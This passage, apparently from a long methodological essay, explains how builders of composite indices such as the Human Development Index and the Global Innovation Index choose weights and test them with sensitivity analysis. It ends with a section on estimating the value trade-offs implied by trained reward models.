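Developers who publish a KL coefficient or a weight rarely explain why they chose that value. Builders of composite indices face more pressure to explain their weights, because governments that dislike their rank look for faults in the method. Decades of these disputes have produced written standards and several methods for setting weights, though many builders still cannot say what their weights imply.

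### What the manuals ask for

The OECD manual, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote, recommends that builders start with a theoretical framework. They should define what they want to measure, divide it into parts and state their criteria for including an indicator, ideally before they look at what data exist. The weights should then follow from the framework. GDP comes closest to this ideal because it weights goods and services by their relative prices, and economic theory gives a reason for using prices. The manual warns that an index in a newer field, such as sustainable development, may be "very subjective".

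By the end of the weighting and aggregation step, a builder should have:

- chosen both procedures with reference to the framework and the data
- considered alternative methods
- discussed whether to correct for correlations between indicators
- discussed whether a surplus on one indicator may make up for a deficit on another
- documented and explained the choices.

The manual recommends writing this documentation at the end of each step instead of reconstructing it later. It leaves other experts in the field to judge which framework is right. According to the manual, no objective method exists for setting the weights, but an index still has value if the whole process is transparent. A builder can therefore meet every requirement and still choose weights that most people would reject, but critics will be able to see which choices to dispute.

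The European Commission's *Toolkit* page, updated in December 2025, still offers the manual to builders, along with software and the Commission's short guide, *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*. The guide says that defining the concept and the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time. It also reminds builders to choose a weighting scheme they can explain to their audience.

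### Ways of setting weights

| Method | Where the weights come from | What the builder assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The builder gives every indicator the same number | A full step on one normalized scale is worth a full step on any other |
| Budget allocation | Experts each divide 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the results | The experts can speak for the people the index affects |
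| Analytic hierarchy process | Experts compare the indicators two at a time | Judgements of importance can serve as exchange rates |
| Public survey | People say how concerned they are about each issue | Concern about an issue matches its value |
| Conjoint analysis | People choose between described scenarios, and a statistical model infers the weights | Choices between imaginary cases reveal real priorities |
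| Principal components | The builder calculates weights from correlations in the data | Patterns of shared variation are a good basis for weights |
| Benefit of the doubt | An algorithm finds the most favourable weights for each country | Countries do best at what they value most |
| User-set weights | Each reader chooses | Readers know what a weight does |

The trade-off that equal weights set depends on the limits used for normalization. The Joint Research Centre's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* compares two hypothetical people. A earns €50,000 and has a health score of 70 out of 100, while B earns €40,000 and has a score of 100. If the income scale runs from €0 to €100,000, equal weights put B ahead by 0.70 to 0.60, and a point of health is worth €1,000. If the scale instead runs from €20,000 to €50,000, the same weights put A ahead by 0.85 to 0.83, and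 a point of health is worth €300.

The weights from budget allocation depend on which experts set them. The OECD manual recommends people who know the whole subject, so a biodiversity index needs experts on biodiversity rather than only on birds. At the top level of a sustainability index, where the builder weighs the economy against the environment, it says the relevant experts are ordinary voters. Experts struggle to stay consistent with more than about ten or twelve indicators. They may also give points based on how urgently a problem needs action rather than how important it is.

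The analytic hierarchy process makes the task easier by asking only about pairs. Experts say which of two indicators is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. In one of the manual's examples, patents are twice as important as royalties and three times as important as internet access, and royalties are twice as important as internet access. With only three indicators, one can find the weights by multiplying each indicator's three ratios (including 1 for itself) and taking the cube root:

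- patents: (1 × 2 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.82
- royalties: (1/2 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.00
- internet: (1/3 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.55

Dividing by the total gives weights of 54%, 30% and 16%. The experts' answers are slightly inconsistent. They judged the first item twice as important as the second and the second twice as important as the third, which implies that the first is four times as important as the third, but they put it at three. The method measures this inconsistency, which is an advantage over simply asking for weights. Here the inconsistency is far below the usual limit. But the experts were asked about importance, and the manual warns that the resulting weights act as trade-offs.

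Principal components analysis is a way to set weights without asking anyone's opinion. It reduces the data to a few factors that account for most of the variation, and the indicators most closely tied to those factors get the most weight. The OECD manual applies it to the Technology Achievement Index. One of the four factors consists almost entirely of university enrolment in science and engineering, which therefore gets a weight of 16%. When the manual uses maximum likelihood, another standard technique, to extract the factors, the weight of enrolment falls to 2%. Few readers of an index would recognize that choosing between two estimation techniques also decides how much science education counts.

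The benefit-of-the-doubt method gives each country its own weights. For country c, an algorithm looks for weights that

maximize Σ w_q × I_qc, subject to Σ w_q × I_qk ≤ 1 for every country k, with no negative weights

where I_qc is the country's normalized value on indicator q. No government can complain about unfair weights, because any others would have given it a lower score. The price is that several countries often tie for first place. Finland, the United States and Sweden all score 1 in the technology index, and a country that already scores 1 can't raise its score by improving. The method also tends to reward the status quo, since it gives the most weight to whatever a country already does well. A country may have many patents because it values them, or because one large company happens to be based there.

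The manual ranks 23 countries with five of these methods. The second column shows the combined weight of technology exports and university enrolment.

| Method | Exports and enrolment | South Korea's rank | Netherlands' rank | Norway's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Factor analysis, using principal components | 23% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Benefit of the doubt | Varies by country | 6 | 7 | 5 |
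| Budget allocation | 36% | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | 46% | 2 | 11 | 16 |

Finland comes first under every method, so the choice matters little at the very top. For Norway it makes a difference of eleven places.

None of these methods except conjoint analysis asks people directly about exchange between values, which is what a weight in a weighted sum controls. Munda and Nardo recommend a procedure that does, the trade-off method. The builder takes two countries that differ on only two indicators and adjusts one value until a decision-maker finds the countries equally good. Suppose a country with 0.8 on health and 0.4 on income is exactly as good as one with 0.6 on health and 0.8 on income. Then

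0.8 × w_health + 0.4 × w_income = 0.6 × w_health + 0.8 × w_income

so health must have twice the weight of income. An index with N indicators needs N − 1 such judgements. Munda and Nardo admit that these are much harder to make than judgements of importance, which is probably why builders avoid them. They are still the right judgements to ask for if the builder is going to add the indicators up.

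The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, lets readers set the weights. Visitors to its website rate eleven topics, such as housing, health and safety, from 0 to 5, and each topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all ratings. Someone who gives health a 5 and every other topic a 1 gives health a third of the total weight. This avoids imposing one set of priorities on everyone. But the OECD still chooses the indicators and the limits of each indicator's scale, so readers only partly control the trade-offs between topics.

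### Facts, values and whose values

In *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, Decancq and Lugo (2010) sort methods for setting weights into three classes. Data-driven weights, such as those from principal components or benefit of the doubt, depend only on how achievements are distributed. Normative weights, such as equal weights and expert opinion, depend only on value judgements. Hybrid weights combine data with people's own valuations, which a researcher can ask about directly or infer from how happy people say they are.

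One objection to data-driven weights goes back to David Hume, who argued that we can't derive what ought to be from what is alone. Correlations can show that two indicators overlap, but not how much either should count. Normative weights avoid this objection, but people disagree about what makes a good life, so whoever picks the weights imposes one view on everyone else. Hybrid methods may have both problems. For instance, if they use people's reported happiness, someone still has to draw a conclusion about value from that fact.

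Decancq and Lugo also describe a way to avoid choosing a single set of weights: accept a range of weights and rank one country above another only if it scores higher under all of them. This leaves some pairs unranked, and depending on the data, there can be many. They cite a study of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 134 could come first under some choice of weights.

Giving every person the same weights also ignores differences in what people want. The Joint Research Centre therefore discusses equivalent income, the income that would leave someone equally well off if they also had perfect health. In its example, A has an income of €50,000 and is 30 points short of perfect health. If A would give up €1,000 to gain each missing point, A's equivalent income is €50,000 − 30 × €1,000 = €20,000. B is already in perfect health and stays at €40,000. Each person can have a different exchange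 rate between income and health, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one for everyone, but needs far more data about what people want.

### Weights that everyone can see and nobody explains

Most well-known indices publish their weights. In 2009 an international commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz called this openness one of their strengths, but it also criticised the normative implications of the weights as "seldom made explicit or justified" (quoted in Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013, *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*).

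Disclosing a weight can even mislead, as Paruolo and colleagues show with another version of their university dean. This dean ranks professors by adding their hours of teaching to their number of publications, and publications again dominate the ranking. To balance the influence of the two criteria, she gives teaching a weight of 0.7 and publications 0.3. A professor sees the new formula, reads the weights as a ranking of importance, and complains that the department disregards publishing.

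The Environmental Performance Index, which grades countries on environmental health and ecosystems, changed its weights for these two objectives from 50–50 in 2010 to 30–70 in 2012. When the Joint Research Centre analysed the 2012 version, it found that the two objectives had relatively balanced influence. A builder who sets unequal weights to balance influence has to say so next to the numbers, or readers will think the weights show its priorities.

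### The price of a year of life

The 2010 Human Development Index is the best-known case of published weights with unexamined implications. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the index since 1990 to draw attention to health and education as well as income. Until 2010 it took the arithmetic mean of three components, each normalized to run from 0 to 1. That year it switched to the geometric mean:

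index = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

Here S covers schooling. The other two components were

L = (life expectancy − 20) / (83.2 − 20)

Y = (ln income − ln 163) / (ln 108,211 − ln 163)

with income per person in dollars adjusted for differences in prices. The three components have equal weights before and after the change.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. At the time he directed research at the World Bank. His calculation takes three steps:

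1. Take the logarithm of the index, which is (ln L + ln S + ln Y)/3.
2. Work out how fast this rises with each component. An extra year raises ln L by about 1/(life expectancy − 20). An extra dollar raises ln Y by about 1/(income × ln(income/163)).
3. Divide the first rate by the second.

The result is

value of a year = income × ln(income/163) / (life expectancy − 20)

Schooling and the upper limits cancel out. With the arithmetic mean and the same limits, a year of life is worth 10.3% of income in every country, because ln(108,211/163)/63.2 = 0.103. The next table uses the country figures from the UNDP's 2010 report.

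| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, geometric mean | Value of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47.0 | $0.51 | $18 |
| Liberia | $320 | 59.1 | $5.51 | $33 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,800 | $8,200 |

(Anyone who repeats the calculation with these rounded incomes will get $0.50 for Zimbabwe.)

The new index therefore valued a year of life at about $9,000 in the richest countries, over 17,000 times its value in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person a year and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. This is because the switch multiplies the value by Y/L, which is below 1 wherever a country's income component (Y) is lower than its life expectancy component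 (L).

Much of Zimbabwe's extreme result comes from the lower limit for income. The UNDP had set it at $163, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008. Zimbabwe's income was now $176, so its Y was close to zero. In a geometric mean, a component near zero makes the other components count for little. With a limit of $100, which the UNDP has since adopted, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, seven times as much, and the ratio to Qatar would have been about 2,600.

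### The defence and the reply

The UNDP's report office had a good reason for dropping the arithmetic mean. Rodríguez, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, gives the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic, which should put more emphasis on health than before. An arithmetic mean gives a gain in health the same value however bad health already is. With a geometric mean, an improvement counts for more where a component is low.

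Rodríguez, who was the office's head of research, also rejects Ravallion's reading of the money values. He argues that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not welfare, and is not a guide to what a society should pay for. Income contributes a lot to capabilities where people lack food and shelter and almost nothing where they are rich, so the ratio of 17,000 to 1 mostly reflects how little income adds in rich countries. He also says that the new formula hardly changed the overall picture, since it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

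In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion answers that the UNDP's position is inconsistent. The UNDP changed the formula because it disliked the old rate of substitution between components, and a rate of substitution is a trade-off. He also argues that the treatment of income doesn't explain the whole result, because the weight on longevity itself fell in poor countries.

The numbers support him on this. Both versions take the logarithm of income, which makes a year of life worth 450 times as much in Qatar as in Zimbabwe, the same as the ratio of their incomes. The geometric mean multiplies that by 38. In Zimbabwe an extra year of life added about 0.0017 to the new index, and it would have added 0.0053 with an arithmetic mean and the same limits. Rodríguez is right that a trade-off inside an index is not a recommended price for a life. But if the index measures capabilities,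 it still implies that 52 cents did more for capabilities in Zimbabwe than a year of life, and he doesn't defend that claim.

*On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey 2018), written for the UNDP, offers a better defence. Fleurbaey argues that an extra year of life is worth more to a person who can spend it in comfort, so it should add less to a poor country's index. This doesn't make saving lives there less urgent, because the worst off get priority later, when someone combines the country results into a judgement about the world. Fleurbaey concedes that the UNDP publishes only the country results, which may confuse readers.

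This justifies a lower value in poor countries but not one as low as 51 cents. Fleurbaey himself says that the zero point of each scale needs either very strong arguments or a check that the conclusions don't depend on it. For a formula like this one, he thinks zero should mark a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. The lowest income on record doesn't meet that standard, since living longer surely still mattered to Zimbabweans in 2008.

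### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Ravallion proposed an alternative that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. It raises each normalized component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. Gains still count for more where a component is low, but the contribution of an extra year no longer depends on income. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion also dropped the logarithm of income and gave no moral argument for doing so.

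Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, compared the two approaches and found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. Zambrano traced each problem to mathematical assumptions and showed how to build an index without those assumptions, asking the public what the trade-offs ought to be.

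A ranking compares countries as they are, and rich countries mostly have long lives and good schools too, so a bad exchange rate between these components seldom changes which of two countries ranks higher. It misleads people when they use the index to judge a change that raises one component and lowers another. Training uses a reward to judge the same kind of change, so a sensible ranking of existing responses would be weak evidence of a sensible exchange rate.

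### How *Doing Business* ended

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a local company. Its overall score was the simple average of ten topic scores, and the Bank published the method. Governments competed to move up the ranking, and some set official targets for their position.

Changes of method caused the first public crisis. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologized to Chile. Its rank had fallen in earlier editions largely because the Bank had changed what it measured, but its government had taken the blame. Romer later said he had seen no sign of deliberate manipulation.

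The second crisis concerned the data. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report, and that December its own review found irregularities in the figures for four countries. The 2018 edition had ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. In September 2021 investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff, under pressure from the Bank's leadership, had looked for ways to raise China's score. Staff had considered changing the method to count Hong Kong's results, but instead changed some of the answers behind three of the topic scores. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended the report that month.

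The weights were equal and public throughout. Documenting the formula would not have prevented either crisis, because the changes were to the definitions and data that went into it. To guard against both, a builder has to keep a dated record of every change, with the reason and the approver's name, and publish the old results recalculated by the new method. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, scores countries on three separate pillars and has no overall ranking.

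## How index builders test whether their choices change the result

A dated record of a builder's choices doesn't show whether those choices affected the result. When the OECD manual compared weighting methods, Norway moved by up to eleven places, but the comparison changed only the weights. Builders also choose how to normalize, how to treat missing data and which indicators to include, so they need a test that changes all of these choices and the weights together.

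### Thousands of versions of one index

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out the standard test in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society in 2005. It treats the builder's choices as uncertain inputs to a calculation:

1. List the choices that a reasonable builder could have made differently, such as the normalization, the weights, the aggregation rule, the treatment of missing data and the set of indicators.
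2. Give each choice a range or a list of options. For example, the weight of health might run from 20% to 40%, and the aggregation rule might be an arithmetic or a geometric mean.
3. Pick an option for every choice at random and recompute the index.
4. Repeat this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and record every country's rank each time.
5. Report each country's median rank and the interval that contains, say, the middle 90% of its ranks.
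6. Divide the variance of the results among the choices.

The first five steps are an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result changes. The last step is a sensitivity analysis, which finds the choices that change it. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that researchers often confuse the two. Of 280 highly cited papers they reviewed, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

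Index builders can test whether including or excluding an indicator changes the result. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025) tested a liveability index with and without population density under different normalization methods. Boroughs in the middle of the ranking moved a lot, while those at the top and bottom mostly kept their places.

### Dividing the variance among the choices

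Let Y be the result of interest, such as a country's rank, and let X_i be one of the choices. If the test draws the choices independently, the first-order index of X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

This is the correlation ratio described earlier, with a choice in place of a component. If the builder settled that choice alone, this share of the variance would disappear on average. The total index is

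T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all choices except X_i]) / Var(Y)

T_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the builder fixed every choice except X_i. The difference between T_i and S_i comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

Suppose country A scores 0.90 on health and 0.42 on income, and country B scores 0.60 on both. The builder is unsure about the aggregation rule and the weights.

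| Aggregation | Weights of health and income | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% and 50% | 0.660 | 0.600 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 40% and 60% | 0.612 | 0.600 | A |
| Geometric mean | 50% and 50% | 0.615 | 0.600 | A |
| Geometric mean | 40% and 60% | 0.570 | 0.600 | B |

Let Y be 1 if A leads and 0 if B does, and let all four versions be equally likely. A leads in three of them, so the variance of Y is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average of Y is 1 with the arithmetic mean and 0.5 with the geometric mean, and the variance of these two averages is 0.0625. The aggregation rule therefore has a first-order index of 0.0625/0.1875, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the weights. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two choices and counts toward both, so each has a total index of 2/3.

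Builders can use first-order indices to decide which choices to research first, starting with those that have a high index. If a choice's total index is near zero, they can settle it either way without affecting the result.

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola tried their method on the Technology Achievement Index. The OECD manual, which they helped write, gives the results for 23 countries. In the next table, Y is the average number of places the countries moved from their published ranks. Y averaged almost three across all the simulations.

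| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization method | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Which indicator to leave out, if any | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Which expert's weights to use | 0.068 | 0.402 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so interactions account for the other half of the variance. The weighting method has a total index of 0.33, but it acts mostly through interactions, so a builder who looked only at the first-order indices would miss its effect. The Netherlands, for instance, did well when a geometric mean was paired with weights from budget allocation, and badly when a non-compensatory rule was paired with weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

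The formulas are harder to interpret when the inputs are correlated. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organizations use AI models, applied them to its indicators instead of its builders' choices. One indicator had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48, although the total can't be lower than the first-order index when inputs are independent. The paper attributes this result to a correlation of −0.30 with another indicator and treats the indices as approximate. Reward components are often more strongly correlated than those two indicators.

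### Why changing one choice at a time isn't enough

In a simpler test, the builder starts from the published index, changes one choice, records the effect and undoes the change before trying the next. In the example of two countries, a builder who started with the arithmetic mean and equal weights would find that A still leads after either change alone. The builder would call the result robust, even though B leads when both choices change.

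According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), changing one choice at a time is still the most common kind of sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how little it covers. If three choices each range from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and varies one choice at a time stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which takes up about half its volume. With ten choices, the equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space. The analyst never tests the corners, where many choices differ from the published version at once.

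Testing one choice at a time is enough if the model is linear, because each change then has the same effect whatever the other choices are. In the review, 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time, but only 7% of the papers clearly had linear models. Composite indices are rarely linear in their builders' choices, because the effect of changing a weight depends on how the value it multiplies was normalized.

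Saltelli and colleagues suggest that researchers often change only one assumption at a time because this makes the cause of each change in the result obvious and keeps the model near settings they trust, while varying assumptions together can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. Single changes are a useful first step, but it is a mistake to stop there. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) recommends testing each assumption alone against a common baseline, then adding the others one by one to show what each contributes.

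### Which choices matter in recent indices

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, reports that switching to a geometric mean changed its ranks most, especially when combined with equal weights. Changing the weighting scheme had the next largest effect, and changing the normalization method had little effect.

The *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers 185 economies, varied its weights, data and normalization together in 1,000 simulations. The weights accounted for 83% of the uncertainty in the ranks, noise in the data for 16%, and normalization for less than 1%. Tarantola and Giachin Ricca (2011) would count this against the index, because they say in *Composite indicators of well-being* that an index has a high "pedigree" if its scores depend little on experts' values and more on uncertainties that better data could reduce. But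 the simulated rankings had an average correlation of 0.997 with the published ranking, so the weights caused most of a very small uncertainty. A builder therefore has to report how large the uncertainty is as well as how much of it each source caused.

Normalization had little effect in all three tests that measured it, including the OECD's. These results don't show that scaling is harmless in general, because the tests measured changes in rank, and the choice of scale can alter an exchange rate without reordering many countries. Each test also covered only the alternatives its builder had listed.

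### The audit of the Global Innovation Index

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranks economies by how innovative they are. Its *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) covers 139 economies, as did the 2025 edition. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has audited the index every year for 15 years. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent test of whether an index builder's choices change the result.

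The index has 78 indicators in seven groups called pillars. Five pillars measure inputs to innovation, such as education, and two measure outputs, such as patents. The auditors ran 5,000 simulations, varying three things together:

| Choice | WIPO's version | What the simulations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Average the indicators that are available | Two methods of estimating the missing values |
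| Aggregation of pillars | Arithmetic mean | A geometric mean, and rules between the two |
| Weight of each input pillar | 20% of the input score | 10% to 30% |
| Weight of each output pillar | 50% of the output score | 40% to 60% |

The 90% interval for rank was less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven. Brunei Darussalam, ranked 88th, had the widest interval, at 33 places. The auditors advise readers not to take the ranks of these seven economies at face value, and to check the intervals before concluding that any economy has risen or fallen since the previous year.

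The audits have also changed the index. Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. On the auditors' recommendation, WIPO then began requiring each economy to have data for at least 66% of the input indicators and 66% of the output indicators. The auditors credit this rule with most of the improvement. It worked by excluding the economies with the least data, which removed some of the uncertainty from the index.

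In their sensitivity analysis, the auditors kept the weights fixed and changed only the aggregation rule and the treatment of missing data. These changes moved only Botswana by more than 20 places. The auditors don't divide the variance among the choices, so readers can't tell how much of Brunei's 33-place interval comes from the weights.

Lagüera González and colleagues also checked each indicator's influence. Foreign investment inflows and growth in labour productivity each explained less than 9% of the variation in their subgroups' scores, and the auditors recommend watching both. A new indicator, the "youth demographic dividend", favours countries with young populations, many of them in Africa, and has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. The auditors recommend showing it as context instead of counting it in the core index, because indicators that correlate negatively with the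 index make it harder to tell countries apart and make ranks more sensitive to the weights.

They stress that this advice is "strictly statistical" and that the decision is WIPO's, but that decision is about values. Dropping an indicator because it conflicts with the others is like removing annotators who disagree with their colleagues. The result becomes more stable, but the index loses a view of innovation that almost none of its other indicators represent.

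### Sensitivity auditing

A Monte Carlo test covers only the choices on the builder's list. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed "sensitivity auditing" to examine the list itself, along with the people who drew it up. They designed it for mathematical models that governments use to make or defend policy, and gave it seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using the model to impress or confuse people instead of informing them.
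2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the modellers have forgotten they made.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty in the inputs.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Be transparent enough for outsiders to reproduce the result.
6. Make sure that the calculation answers the right question.
7. Test all the assumptions together, with the focus on the result that people will use.

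The last rule is to do ordinary sensitivity analysis properly. The others mostly require judgement, and the paper calls for people affected by the model to take part as well as experts. A later restatement, *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017), says auditors should also examine motives, power relations and what the modellers "assumed out".

One of the examples from 2012 concerns an estimate by the Dutch public health institute. The government had asked the institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause, if they caused any. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, on top of about 110. Other researchers then went through the calculation and identified 35 assumptions, some of which the institute's report had not stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the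 answer, and placed first the assumption that the power lines' magnetic fields cause leukaemia at all.

The workshop found that the most problematic assumptions were in input figures that the institute had taken from other disciplines, so varying the parameters of its own calculation would not have revealed them. Developers of a reward pipeline would similarly miss assumptions in their data and filters if they varied the reward's coefficients but took the filtered preference data as given.

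The same approach shows that simulations of the Global Innovation Index hold several choices fixed. Lagüera González and colleagues name seven kinds of assumption that directly affect the ranks, and they vary three. They don't vary the grouping into pillars, the choice of indicators, the treatment of outliers or the normalization. They also keep inputs and outputs equally important in every simulation, because WIPO treats that as a principle of the index. Someone who thinks a country's innovations matter more than its spending on research would want that principle tested first.

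*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adapts sensitivity auditing to language models. Before testing a model, auditors using this method specify what the model should do, where people will use it and whom it may affect, such as job applicants whose CVs it screens.

### How much a passed test proves

Anyone who wants a reassuring result can choose narrow ranges. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, varied the weights of its two heaviest categories by 5 percentage points. The rankings then had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the original. This is unsurprising, since each category had a weight of only 20% and people who disagree about values could easily want 10% or 40%. (The index also switched to a geometric mean, which moved countries by about one place on average.)

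Sometimes the limits set on a test partly determine its result. The auditors of the Global Innovation Index also recalculated it with the benefit-of-the-doubt method, which gives every economy its most favourable weights, and found a correlation of 0.995 with the published scores. But they had required every pillar to contribute between 5% and 20% of an economy's score, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the close match. For Malawi and Venezuela, the limits even led to lower scores than WIPO's ordinary weights.

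Saltelli and colleagues describe how engineers assessing the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water would seep through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year, or 3,000 times the top of the range. Running more simulations within the assumed range could not have revealed the error.

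The best reply is a standard that Saltelli and colleagues take from the economist Edward Leamer. A conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the range of results is "narrow enough to be useful". Someone has to judge what is credible, but critics can dispute a published range more easily than a single unexplained number. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* adds the safeguards of fixing the ranges before running the analysis and reporting where the conclusions change. I think people who disagree with the builder should propose some of the ranges.

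A stable ranking can also be wrong, because if all the indicators leave out something important, every simulation will too. Lagüera González and colleagues accept this, calling statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient. Correlated indicators, like those in the 2009 Human Development Index, keep the ranks stable under almost any weights, which makes the problem worse.

A test based on ranks can also miss a change in exchange rates, such as the fall in the value of a year of life in the 2010 version of that index. To catch such changes, a builder can set Y to the exchange rate between income and life expectancy. The builder can record this rate for each version of the index in the same simulations, then use the same formulas to find which choice changes it most. For a reward, this result is more useful than one based on ranks.

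An auditor invited by an index's owner may be too lenient. The Joint Research Centre audits indices at their developers' request. It also decided with the developers of the Global Innovation Index how to treat outliers and use weights, so its audits partly assess its own advice. The 2025 audit praises the index warmly, and its conclusion mistakenly overstates how stable the ranks are. It names five economies with very uncertain ranks and reports that 81% of economies stay within three places of their median rank. Both statements match WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index*. The 2025 results, given earlier in the same document, are seven economies and 73%.

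This looks like text carried over from the year before rather than an attempt to flatter the index. But it made the ranking seem more robust than it was, and neither the auditors nor WIPO caught it before publication. Readers could catch it because the auditors also published their detailed results, including an interval for every economy. The stricter data rule and the auditors' criticism of the youth indicator are further evidence that an invited audit has some value.

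The best protection is letting outsiders rerun the whole test with the original data and code. Saltelli and colleagues recommend this, but they concede that researchers have little incentive to do the work unless a model is already controversial.

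## Measuring the trade-offs a trained reward model makes

Outsiders can rerun an index if its builder publishes the formula and the data. A reward model fitted to preference pairs has no formula that lists its values, so even its developer has to estimate how it trades one value against another. The methods an auditor can use depend on what the developer shares.

| What the auditor has | Method | What it estimates |
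|---|---|---|
| Scores for existing responses | Label the responses and regress the scores on the labels | Average reward for each feature |
| Preference pairs | Compare chosen and rejected responses | Features that predict people's choices |
| The ability to score new responses | Rewrite a response to change one attribute | Effect of that attribute on the score |
| The reward model's internals | Read its features and their weights | Contribution of each feature to a score |
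| Its internals and training data | Influence functions | Training pairs behind a given preference |
| The trained policy | Fit a model of choice to its behaviour | Weights that would reproduce its choices |

### Regressing scores on labelled features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two were the values that the dataset was supposed to teach, and the other 17 were properties that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence. They then fitted

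score = constant for the pair + Σ β_feature × label + error

Each label is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A feature's β is how many points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same, so the ratio of two βs is the exchange rate between those features.

The team applied this to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on the same three general datasets, and the second was also trained on Anthropic's pairs.

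| Feature | β without Anthropic's pairs | β with Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The first model gave harmless responses lower scores than harmful ones. In the second, eloquence offset about two fifths of the penalty for harm. Nobody wrote that rate down, and a developer might well want to lower it.

The estimates are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Each pair has its own constant, so a pair affects a feature's β only if its two responses have different labels for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so only about 43,000 pairs determine those two coefficients.

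The labels are also uncertain. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models relabel 1% of the data, the harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of the eloquence and sentiment labels were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The coefficient of 0.81 may therefore apply only to eloquence as GPT-4 Turbo labels it.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Revel and colleagues followed standard practice and left out any feature that the others predicted too well. They measured this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. Their limit of 5 corresponds to an R² of 0.8.

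In HelpSteer2, the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is enough to give a variance inflation factor of 8.6. An auditor who applied the rule to this dataset would have to drop one of the two attributes. The remaining attribute's coefficient would then absorb the dropped one's influence, which would hide how the reward model trades one for the other.

A reward model's scores can also contradict the labels in its own training data. The second OpenAssistant model gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of Anthropic's pairs. The annotators may have mislabeled some of these pairs. Where both reward models scored the rejected response higher, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the annotators' only 34% of the time.

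### What separates chosen from rejected responses

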